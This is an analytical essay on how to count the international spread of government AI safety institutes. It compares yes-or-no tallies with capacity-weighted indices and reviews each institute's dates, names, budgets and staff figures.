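# Capacity-weighted indices for counting the spread of AI safety institutes

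## AI safety institutes and the study of how policies spread

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems or develops the science of testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched an international network of them. People who track this growth usually use a binary count, which gives each country a 1 if it has an institute and a 0 if it does not. A capacity-weighted index would replace each 1 with a capacity score, which rates how much the institute has or can do using measures such as budget, technical staff, computing power, legal powers and published tests. The choice between the two bears on the old question in political science of why governments adopt policies that other governments already have.

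### The institutes and their network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park.

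The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a new body that would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it makes it easier for someone to carry out a cyberattack or obtain a biological weapon. The institute would not regulate anyone, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

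The U.S. Department of Commerce announced an American institute in the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The new institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would help develop standards for testing AI models, provide environments for researchers to evaluate them, and work with the British institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes other governments' responses to the British launch, which varied in warmth. Singapore agreed to collaborate on testing, Canada and Japan welcomed the initiative, and Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice".

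Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese bodies the "first wave". They find that all three are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. By October 2024 they could list seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, though the later ones fit the pattern less closely. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. The European Union's AI Office tests models but also regulates the union's AI market.

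In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), issued at the second summit and published by the UK government, ten countries and the European Union declared a shared ambition to build an international network. They praised efforts to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions" that do safety research, do testing or write guidance, a description broad enough to include much more than the first wave of institutes. The network opened in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not among the members. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the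 participants as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so membership never required an institute in the narrow sense.

Work within the network was uneven from the start. Before the San Francisco meeting, the members completed their first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. It covered general academic knowledge, a type of factual error and performance in several languages. Experts from three of the ten members (the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore) led the test, according to NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024).

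In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the network's priorities had evolved and that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. The British member had already been renamed the AI Security Institute. The membership has not changed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for evaluators.

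### Diffusion and reactions to a common pressure

The order in which countries announced AI safety institutes cannot alone establish that later countries were following earlier ones. Journalists describe the spread that way, and they may be right. TIME, reporting from the San Francisco launch, wrote that after the British and American announcements "other countries followed suit".

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choices influence another's. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, gives the standard definition. Diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The null hypothesis, which a researcher must first reject, is that each government decides independently.

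Governments can adopt the same policy at about the same time without influencing one another. Simmons and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that cheaper transport and communication made closed economies more costly to maintain everywhere, so governments might all have opened their markets independently. The release of ChatGPT is a parallel case. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the British founding paper, and every other government saw the same product in the same months.

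The two explanations are hard to separate in Germany's case. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that the issue gained wider attention there during a public debate about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and its possible use in cyberattacks on the financial system. That looks like a reaction to a shared threat. But Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe the British institute as an inspiration for the plan and treat the decision as fulfilling what Germany had signed in Seoul. Both accounts can be true, since the threat may explain when Germany acted and the foreign example may explain the form it chose for the institute.

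Statistical studies try to separate the two with a variable called a spatial lag. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the field, explains it as a weighted average of other countries' policies, usually from the year before:

Lᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · yⱼ(t − 1)

Here yⱼ is the policy of country j, and the weight wᵢⱼ measures how closely country i is tied to country j, for example through a common border or competition for the same export markets. The researcher then tests whether L helps predict what country i does after accounting for domestic conditions and international pressures. A separate term for each year can absorb shocks that hit all countries at once, though Gilardi warns that such terms don't solve every problem. The weights measure ties between countries, not how substantial each country's policy is. If y can only be 0 or 1, an institute with a hundred engineers adds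 as much to L as one with only a web page, provided the ties are equally close.

### How one government's choice affects another's

Suppose that a researcher has shown interdependence. The reasons for it remain open, and the literature sorts them into a few mechanisms.

Learning means that a government responds to evidence of how a policy worked elsewhere. Gilardi's example is the smoking ban in bars and restaurants. Italy introduced one with little trouble, surprising observers who had expected Italians to ignore it, and its experience became a persuasive argument for a ban in Switzerland. In the idealised version, policymakers start with a rough belief about what a policy will do and revise it as results come in. They revise it more if the results are consistent and less if their initial belief was strong. In practice, policymakers take shortcuts and give vivid or nearby cases too much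 weight. They can also learn the wrong lesson, but the process is still learning because perceived results drive it. Success abroad should therefore raise the chance of adoption at home.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that similar organisations arose in ten other countries, partly in recognition of the British institute's success and often with British help. (Published counts of institutes differ.) This amounts to a claim that the policy spread through learning. British help is evidence of a connection between governments, but the institute's success is harder to credit as a cause, because the network already had all ten of its members in November 2024, when the British institute was a year old, and part of the record that Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise dates from later.

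Emulation means that a government adopts a policy because its peers regard it as appropriate, regardless of its results. Gilardi discusses inviting foreign observers to monitor elections. On one account, governments committed to democracy first did this to signal good faith. Once enough of them had done so, refusing to invite observers looked like an admission that elections would be unfair. Governments that did not intend to hold fair elections then started inviting observers too, even though they risked a damning report. By 2006, international observers monitored more than 80% of elections in countries without a consolidated democracy.

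Competition means that a government acts to attract or keep economic resources that might otherwise go to a rival. Tax is the usual example. If one country cuts its corporate rate to attract investment, its neighbours have a reason to cut theirs. Governments also have a competitive motive for creating AI safety institutes, though a less direct one. British ministers presented their institute as a way to make the country a global hub for safety research and to speed up the adoption of AI at home.

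Scholars disagree about whether coercion belongs among the mechanisms of policy diffusion. Coercion covers cases in which a powerful state or international organisation imposes a policy, as when the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. Simmons and colleagues count it as a mechanism, and so do Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019), in *The politics of policy diffusion*. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, reserve the term diffusion for "uncoordinated interdependence", which fits poorly with a lender dictating terms. Gilardi thought in 2012 that hierarchical pressure does not belong in the definition, although he covered it because so much of the literature does, and Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) list only learning, emulation and competition. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, accept that the four mechanisms have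 become standard but argue that the set as a whole has major shortcomings.

For the institutes, learning is harder to distinguish from emulation. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction blurs when policymakers rely on shortcuts, since a government that follows countries it feels close to may be gathering evidence or following fashion. They describe a study by Lee and Strang of cuts to public-sector employment in rich countries. Governments there learned from evidence that cuts helped the economy, which agreed with prevailing expert opinion, but discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped.

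### Adoption curves and the extent of adoption

An adoption curve plots total adoption over time. For many innovations it forms a stretched S, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as likely adopters run out. Simmons and colleagues found this shape in the worldwide spread of privatisation, financial openness and democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. The shape alone does not show that governments copied each other, because governments that respond to the same pressure at different speeds can also produce it.

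In its usual form the curve adds up ones and zeros. If aᵢ(t) is 1 once country i has an institute and 0 before that, the height of the curve is

N(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)

and a weighted curve multiplies each term by the institute's capacity score cᵢ(t):

C(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) · cᵢ(t)

A hypothetical example shows how much a binary count and a capacity-weighted total can differ. Suppose two institutes open first, each with a score of 1, and eight more follow, each with a score of 0.05. The binary count rises from 2 to 10, which looks like wide adoption, but the weighted total rises only from 2 to 2.4.

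The two curves differ because one tracks whether a country adopts and the other tracks how far it adopts, which varies widely among institutes. In autumn 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's resources at around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the American one's at $10 million and about a dozen staff. They could find no clear funding figure for Japan or France. A binary count moves Germany from 0 to 1 for its new institute, although much about the institute is unsettled. Pralle and colleagues report that it will start as a "virtual" institution, drawing on existing capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator, and that its permanent legal form, its financial flexibility and the full scope of its mandate remain open.

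Research on policy diffusion has already found gaps between adopting a policy and carrying it out. Simmons and colleagues cite work by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to the influence of an international norm on governments that lacked the means to act on it, and not necessarily to bad faith. Gilardi reports a similar gap for labour rights, where trade with countries that protect workers well affected a government's laws more than their implementation.

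Measuring extent is also difficult, because a large figure can reflect a country's starting position as much as its commitment. When Simmons and colleagues charted privatisation by the value of assets sold relative to the size of the economy, the regional curves were jagged, and Eastern Europe stood out largely because its governments had owned the most to begin with. An institute's budget could likewise reflect its country's starting position as much as its commitment.

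Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes as one of the first models of AI governance, perhaps the first, that different governments have adopted in similar form. They do not address why governments did so. If many of the institutes exist in little more than name, does a rising count show that governments learned from results elsewhere, copied a model their peers respect, or did neither?

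## What lists and maps of institutes count

Even a yes-or-no count needs a rule for what qualifies as an institute. Published counts are based on different rules, and their totals range from seven to eleven. Two lists can also have the same total but include different countries.

### The published tallies

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed seven jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The European Union's AI Office, Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and France's AI evaluation centre were not called AI safety institutes. Araujo and colleagues included them because other analysts already grouped them with the institutes, some governments described their own body as one, and the bodies acted as institutes in international meetings. They point out that names vary in other fields too. For example, environmental policy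 is handled by a ministry in Brazil and an agency in the United States.

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider rule, counting networks, laboratories and consortiums as well as institutes. The index, released in February 2025, rates 40 countries on their readiness for AI safety risks. It lists nine of them, and the European Union, as having set up or designated such a body. The nine are Argentina, Canada, China, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An appendix lists eleven bodies, because the United Kingdom and the United States have two each. The United Kingdom's second body is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the United States' second is a consortium of outside organisations that NIST formed in February 2024.

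The international network also has ten members, but only eight of them are among the ten jurisdictions the index counts. The network includes Australia and Kenya instead of Argentina and China. The index could not have counted Kenya, which is not among the 40 countries it covers.

The most recent large tally is a world map in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The map has three categories: established, announced but still in development, and network member with no formal institute. The accompanying text describes the institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel as fully operational and adds that India and France have launched theirs. It lists Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil as in development, and Kenya and Australia as network members without an institute. It mentions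 the EU's AI Office separately. The total of seven countries with an institute is the same as in Araujo and colleagues' list, but only five jurisdictions are on both.

Wählisch, writing in September 2026, named eleven places that had established comparable institutes. His list consists of the ten network members and India.

### Why the lists disagree

Argentina and China appear on only one list, in both cases because the compilers define an institute loosely. Argentina's entry is an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The government notice that Zeng and colleagues cite for it concerns new tools against cybercrime, so the unit appears to use AI for police work rather than to test advanced AI systems.

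China's case is less clear-cut. Zeng and colleagues list the China AI Development and Safety Network, dated September 2024. Araujo and colleagues considered what they call the Chinese AI Safety Network but left it out because it seemed to have little government involvement. It had no Chinese-language website, and they could not tell whether the projects on its English site owed anything to the network or were work its members would have done anyway. Their judgement dates from autumn 2024, when the network was new, and may no longer hold. Zeng and colleagues also had a closer view, since several of the organisations behind their index are in Beijing and Chinese public funds paid for it. That could have made them better informed or more lenient, and the index has no stated test for government backing that would help to decide which.

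The Stanford map lists the Canadian and South Korean institutes as still in development, apparently because its data is old. Zeng and colleagues date the Canadian institute to 12 November 2024 and the Korean one to 27 November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute had published a paper on what information evaluators should share by mid-2026. The evidence for Korea is thinner, though its institute has its own website and Wählisch counts it as established.

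The map's stated source is *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, an overview by Kore and Dhawan that All Tech Is Human published in 2025. The overview counts an institute as established only if it has defined leadership, funding and a working framework, and as in development if a government has formally announced it but it is still in planning or has only begun. These definitions are sensible but need regular updating. Stanford HAI also uses the old names of the network and of the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025.

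The lists agree that France has an institute but disagree on which body it is. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted the AI evaluation centre, a project of the computer science institute Inria and the testing laboratory LNE. Stanford HAI names Current AI as the French institute. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) publishes as the French member of the network. Wählisch explains that it brings together four existing organisations and is not a separate legal entity. A binary count gives France a 1 whichever body the compiler chose. A capacity score would be wrong if the compiler chose the wrong body, because it depends on the staff and budget of a particular organisation.

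The evidence on five other countries is weaker. Stanford HAI describes Israel's AI Security Research Unit as fully operational, but Kore and Dhawan mention Israel only as part of an emerging second wave, and Wählisch leaves it out. Stanford HAI and Wählisch both list an institute in India, though Stanford HAI does not list it among the fully operational ones. Wählisch includes Australia and Kenya, but the Stanford map shows no institute in either. The map relies on a source from 2025, so Australia may have set one up since then. But Wählisch's list matches the network's membership so closely that he may be counting members. The sources do not really conflict on Brazil. Kore and Dhawan report that it announced an institute for environmental applications at the Paris summit in February 2025, and none of the tallies lists it as operating.

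The Stanford map shows Germany as "in development", but the map's source dates from 2025, the year before the German government decided to create an institute. Kore and Dhawan may have included Germany because it signed the Seoul statement. If so, the category mixes general promises to support such institutes with plans to open one.

### Announcement, designation and first operation

Germany is also the best case for choosing a dating rule, because its steps are recent and well recorded. The day after the National Security Council's decision of 8 June 2026, Die Zeit's headline *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) described the government as founding the institute. Pralle and colleagues write that a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that the core of the virtual institute was already at work. The formal announcement came on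 31 August, and dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that the institute had started without a photo call or ceremony. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) treats the August announcement as the opening. A researcher could defend any of these three dates, which fall within twelve weeks of each other.

The gaps are longer in other countries. Canada announced its institute in April 2024 and launched it in November. Araujo and colleagues had already counted it in October, though they noted that no public news had followed the announcement. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received its set-up funding in 2022, and the government designated it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. Singapore would come before Britain if institutes were dated by the age of the organisation. For France, the agreement between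 Inria and LNE dates from 22 May 2024, and INESIA from 31 January 2025 according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

These choices change the order of adoption. Canada comes before Singapore if institutes are dated by their announcement, but after it if they are dated by when they began. France comes before South Korea if its adoption is dated to the May 2024 agreement, but after it if dated to the creation of INESIA. The order matters in a study of diffusion because a government can only respond to what others have already done. Suppose a researcher uses yearly data and gives each of the ten network members a weight of 0.1 in the spatial lag for a country outside the network. Dating France's adoption to 2025 instead of 2024 lowers that country's lag for 2025 by 0.1.

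Zeng and colleagues use different kinds of events to date the institutes. Their appendix puts them all in one column, for the date "of establishment or public disclosure". Canada's date is the launch, seven months after the announcement. France's is the signing of an agreement to set up an evaluation programme. The American institute has the date of its announcement, 1 November 2023, and the British one has the date of its establishment, a day later. The appendix dates Argentina's unit to August 2024, but a timeline in the same document apparently dates it to July. These inconsistencies are small, but they can change which country appears to have moved first.

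A consistent researcher would record three dates for each country and run the analysis separately with each date. The first is the government's first public commitment to create or designate a particular body. The second is the legal or administrative act that creates the body or gives an existing one the role. The third is the first outside evidence of work, such as a published test or a technical paper. The first date best suits a theory about decisions. The third is better for studying what other governments could have learned from the institute, since they could learn nothing from its work before it had done any.

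### Renaming and closure

Counting only institutes named "AI safety institute" would exclude the two countries that started the movement. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The count would also depend on translation. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so Wählisch writes of an "AI Security Institute" and Pralle and colleagues of an "AI Safety and Security Institute".

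A change of name can still come with a real change of mission. Kore and Dhawan report that the British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and Wählisch writes that the American institute's revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. NIST also renamed its consortium, which will now focus on AI innovation and adoption. It is practical to treat a renamed body as the same adopter as long as it continues to test advanced systems or develop methods for testing them, and to record the change of mission separately. The British and American institutes would then stay in the count. The consortium would need to be reassessed, but the US total would be the same either way.

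Closure needs its own date. If country i's institute starts at time sᵢ and closes at time eᵢ, then

aᵢ(t) = 1 if sᵢ ≤ t < eᵢ, and 0 otherwise

with eᵢ left open while the institute exists. A tally that records only sᵢ can never fall. Its curve would level off at the same height whether every institute survived or half of them had shut. None of the published tallies records a closure, and none has a column for one.

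### Sixteen jurisdictions under three rules

The table applies three rules to every jurisdiction in any of the tallies, as of September 2026. The name rule requires the body's current official English name to include "AI safety institute" or "AI safety and security institute". Under the function rule, the body can have any name but must have government backing and work on testing advanced AI. The membership rule requires a seat in the international network. "Unclear" means that the sources conflict or give too little information to decide.

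| Jurisdiction | Body | Possible adoption dates | Name | Function | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | April 2023 (taskforce); 2 November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 or May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 14 February 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
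| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | 2022 (centre funded); May 2024 (designated) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | April 2024 (announced); 12 November 2024 (launched) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | INESIA | 22 May 2024 (agreement); 31 January 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 27 November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute | 8 June 2026 (decided); 31 August 2026 (announced) | Yes | Yes | No |
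| India | AI Safety Institute | No date in the tallies | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Israel | AI Security Research Unit | No date in the tallies | No | Unclear | No |
| Australia | Unclear | No date in the tallies | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Kenya | Unclear | No date in the tallies | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| China | AI Development and Safety Network | September 2024 | No | Unclear | No |
| Argentina | AI Unit for Security | July or August 2024 | No | No | No |
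| Brazil | Planned institute | February 2025 (announced) | No | No | No |
| **Count** | | | **6, or up to 8** | **9, or up to 14** | **10** |

Only Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea pass all three tests. Membership gives the most certain count because the network publishes its own list, but it reflects diplomacy as much as institutions. For example, Germany has a working body but is not a member, while Australia and Kenya joined in 2024 and sources still disagree about whether either has an institute. The function rule comes closest to what people usually mean by an AI safety institute. It also leaves the most cases open, and settling them would require checking what each body has done.

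### How the index scores national institutions

The *Global Index for AI Safety* includes institutions in a country's score instead of only counting them. It has six pillars divided into twelve dimensions. The pillar on national institutions has a single dimension, and a high score there means that a country is ahead in building an institutional basis for dealing with AI safety risks. Its purpose is close to that of a capacity score.

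Zeng and colleagues describe their method for national institutions only as "Public Information Survey". For most of the other dimensions, they explain where the numbers come from. They take AI incidents from a monitor run by the OECD and convert them to a common scale by percentile. They search a named database for research papers, using keywords and a language model to pick out those about safety. For international participation, they count how often a country took part in ten listed activities.

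The phrase omits nearly everything another researcher would need to repeat the scoring, including the sources searched, the languages used and the test a body had to pass. It is unclear whether a country received full marks for having any body at all or partial marks for a weak one, and whether Britain and the United States received extra marks for a second body. Zeng and colleagues also do not explain whether staff, money or legal status counted, who assigned the scores, or whether anyone checked them. They print overall scores for all 40 countries but no separate figures for this pillar.

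Argentina's result shows how much could depend on those choices. The index records no safety law, no technical framework and none of the ten international activities for Argentina, yet it ranks 13th with 27.9 points. Denmark and Peru have the same blanks and score 19.1 and 15.8. National institutions is the only pillar in which Argentina has an entry and they do not. The security unit may well explain much of the gap, and if so, a body that probably tests no AI systems lifted Argentina above Italy, India and Switzerland. But the total also includes cybersecurity, incidents and research, and Argentina, Denmark and Peru differ on those too. If the six pillars had equal weight, full marks for institutions would be worth 16.7 points, more than the gap between Argentina and either country. The published figures are therefore consistent with Argentina receiving partial marks for institutions, or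 full marks offset by weaker results elsewhere.

The index is therefore a poor source of ready-made weights for institutes. Its list of bodies, with dates and links, is more useful than its scores because readers can check each entry and remove any that fail a stricter test.

### The case for a yes-or-no count

There is still a good argument for keeping binary tallies. Theories of policy diffusion are meant to explain governments' choices, and creating an institute is one of them. It happens once, usually in public, and a researcher can find the date in a decree, speech or press release. The institute's size ten years later depends on budgets, elections, the national labour market for engineers and many other things that have little to do with why the government wanted one.

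Weighting could even hide the imitation a researcher is looking for. Emulation theory predicts that some governments will adopt a respected model in name but give it few resources. A binary count includes each of those adoptions in full, whereas a weighted total would hardly rise. A yes-or-no question is also easier to answer consistently than a question of degree, particularly while many institutes publish few figures on their budgets and staff.

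The point about emulation is the strongest of these, and it is a reason to keep the date of adoption as a separate variable. The claim that a binary count is simple is weaker. Applying the function rule to sixteen candidates gives anywhere from nine to fourteen institutes, and most of the disagreement is about whether a body does enough to qualify. A binary coder therefore has to judge capacity, as someone building an index does. The coder applies a single threshold, which published tallies rarely state, and then discards how far above or below it each body was.

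The argument also rests on the decision being more of a single event than it is. Germany has chosen to have an institute, and Pralle and colleagues report that the ministry plans to widen its subject matter and capacity in a second phase. That will be another decision, which the British or French example could influence as much as it influenced the first, but a variable that is already 1 for Germany would not change.

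A binary count also gives a working institute and a nominal one equal influence in the spatial lag. This is a problem for measuring the influence of foreign institutes, but a yes-or-no variable can still record whether a government has adopted its own. A study could use the date of adoption as the outcome and weight foreign institutes by capacity scores, if there are enough data to calculate the scores.

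## What public records show about budgets, staff and computing power

Official documents give a budget for the institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, and the British government also reports how many technical staff its institute has. For other institutes, most figures come from think tanks and blogs. Some are annual budgets, some are start-up grants and some cover a much larger body, so they cannot be used in a capacity score without adjustment.

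### British and American records

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published its research budgets to 2030 in October 2025. DSIT (2025) lists the institute's budget separately, at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% in cash terms after the first year. According to a footnote, the funding reflects plans to maintain current operations.

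The headcount comes from the department's annual report and accounts, published in July (DSIT, 2026), in which the permanent secretary wrote that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. His statement does not give a total that includes managers, policy officials and support staff.

The government has since promised more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures on 24 October, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it includes an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the institute. The annual budget would rise to £180 million if this were all spent in one year on top of the existing plan, or to £90 million if it were spread over four years. A careful coder would record the £120 million as a pledge and leave the annual figure at £60 million until the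 spending period is known.

The American institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is harder to state because several official documents give different numbers. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to the spending agreement's explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ.

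NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from June (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme that the slides added to the centre's increase. NIST requested $73 million for the programme in 2027, which is $17 million more than the $56 million it received in 2026, but only $16 million more than the 2026 figure adjusted for inflation. $27 million is therefore the better figure for the centre.

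Congress does not have to grant the request. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for the centre in 2027. It wanted part of that to fund a grant programme on the security and location tracking of AI chips, so some of the money would go to outside organisations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for the centre.

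### Figures that circulate second-hand

In 2024, when most of the institutes were new, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that most annual budgets were around $10 million. Britain was the main exception, with about £50 million a year. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. CSIS relied partly on private conversations with officials, so readers cannot trace all of its numbers to a document.

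CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* covers six of the institutes in detail. Its table lists British funding as £100 million, "secured until 2030". According to the text, the £100 million was the initial investment, and the government had separately promised to maintain the institute's 2024/25 funding level until 2030. The £100 million is therefore neither the total up to 2030, which would be about £14 million a year over seven financial years, nor the amount for each year. The official plan is £60 million to £66 million a year.

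Later figures come mostly from veda.ng, a personal blog that surveyed the institutes in August 2026, and some are easier to check than others. The blog lists more than 125 staff at the European Union's AI Office, citing an official page that it dates to 13 August 2026. For Japan's staff of about 23 and Singapore's budget of S$10 million a year, it cites only "public write-ups". The Japanese figure is within the range that CSIS gave for 2024, so it is plausible but may be two years old. The Japanese government has said it will double the institute's size and budget.

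CFG puts the 2022 set-up grant for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre at S$50 million. The blog treats Singapore's S$10 million a year as separate from that grant. But if the grant was meant to last five years, it would average S$10 million a year, so the two figures may describe the same money.

Both think tanks report that Canada pledged C$50 million. CFG gives the period as five years, from the 2024 federal budget, whereas CSIS wrote that the government had not specified one. Hey.paris, another personal blog, reports that the Australian government announced an institute on 25 November 2025, to start work in early 2026. It puts the funding at A$29.9 million but gives no period. Several of the published tallies predate the announcement, which helps to explain why they disagree about Australia.

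According to veda.ng, India has allocated ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million; a crore is ten million) to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of its ₹10,372 crore national AI mission. India's AI safety institute, announced on 30 January 2025, belongs to that part of the mission but might not receive all of its money.

A coder who used the nearest available number for South Korea's AI safety institute could be far off. The government budgeted ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026, but according to veda.ng this is industrial policy and has little to do with the institute's running costs. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public research organisation. Neither the blog nor the think tank gives a budget for the safety institute. In France, INESIA's costs may be spread across the budgets of its four member organisations.

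Second-hand figures also go out of date without any sign. hey.paris still listed the British institute as having over 30 technical staff in its article on the new Australian one. The British government reported more than three times as many the following July.

### Codes for missing figures

The spreadsheet uses four codes instead of blank cells, which prevents users from treating every blank as a zero or assuming that every government with a blank is being secretive.

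- *Zero* means that an official source states that the institute has none of the thing in question.
- *Not published* means that a coder searched a stated list of official documents for a given year and found no figure.
- *Not separable* means that an official figure exists, but only for a larger body or programme.
- *Unchecked* means that a coder still has to search the official documents.

The codes carry different amounts of information. When a figure is coded as not separable, the total for the programme that contains the institute is still an upper limit, since the institute cannot have more staff than the whole programme. A figure coded as not published has no such limit, but the code does record that the government has not released it. An unchecked cell means only that the records have not yet been checked.

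Each code should apply to a particular document and year, not permanently to an institute. A coder who had only the Senate summary would record the American centre's 2027 budget as not separable from NIST's, but the House report of the same year gives a separate figure.

The table applies the codes to ten jurisdictions. A figure is "official" if a government document gives it, and "second-hand" if it comes from a think tank, news organisation or blog, even one that cites an official source.

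| Jurisdiction | Annual budget | Staff | Computing power | Date of figures | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30; further £120m pledged, period unchecked | Over 100 technical | "Substantial"; quantity unchecked | October 2025 (plan); July 2026 (staff); October 2026 (pledge) | Official for the plan and staff: DSIT, DSIT. Second-hand for the pledge and computing: Hürriyet Daily News, veda.ng |
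| United States | Up to $10m in 2026; $27m requested for 2027 | Not separable: 93 positions in NIST's whole AI programme | Not separable in the budget submission | 2026 | Official for the request and positions: NIST. Second-hand for the ceiling: Federal Budget IQ |
| European Union | Unchecked; €46.5m in start-up money | Over 125 in the whole AI Office | Unchecked | 2024 (money); August 2026 (staff) | Second-hand: CFG, veda.ng |
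| Japan | Unchecked | About 23 | Unchecked | Undated figure, repeated in 2026 | Second-hand, original unnamed: veda.ng |
| Singapore | S$10m, possibly part of a S$50m grant | Unchecked | Unchecked | 2022 (grant); undated (annual figure) | Second-hand: CFG, veda.ng |
| South Korea | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | None |
| Canada | C$10m on average, if C$50m covers five years | Unchecked | Unchecked | 2024 | Second-hand, with the period in doubt: CSIS, CFG |
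| France | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | None |
| India | Not separable: ₹20.46 crore for a wider programme | Unchecked | Unchecked | Undated figure, repeated in 2026 | Second-hand: veda.ng |
| Australia | Unchecked; A$29.9m in total | Unchecked | Unchecked | November 2025 | Second-hand: hey.paris |

No cell in the table contains a confirmed zero. Only the United Kingdom has an official figure for both money and technical staff, and no country has a number for computing power. This partly reflects where the search has been most thorough, so the table does not show that Britain is the only transparent government.

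### Pledged, allocated and spent money

A government announces a sum, allocates money for a particular year, commits it through salaries and contracts, and then pays it. The amounts can differ a great deal at each stage. CSIS reported that the American budget for 2025 included a request for an extra $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work. The following year, the centre's ceiling was $10 million.

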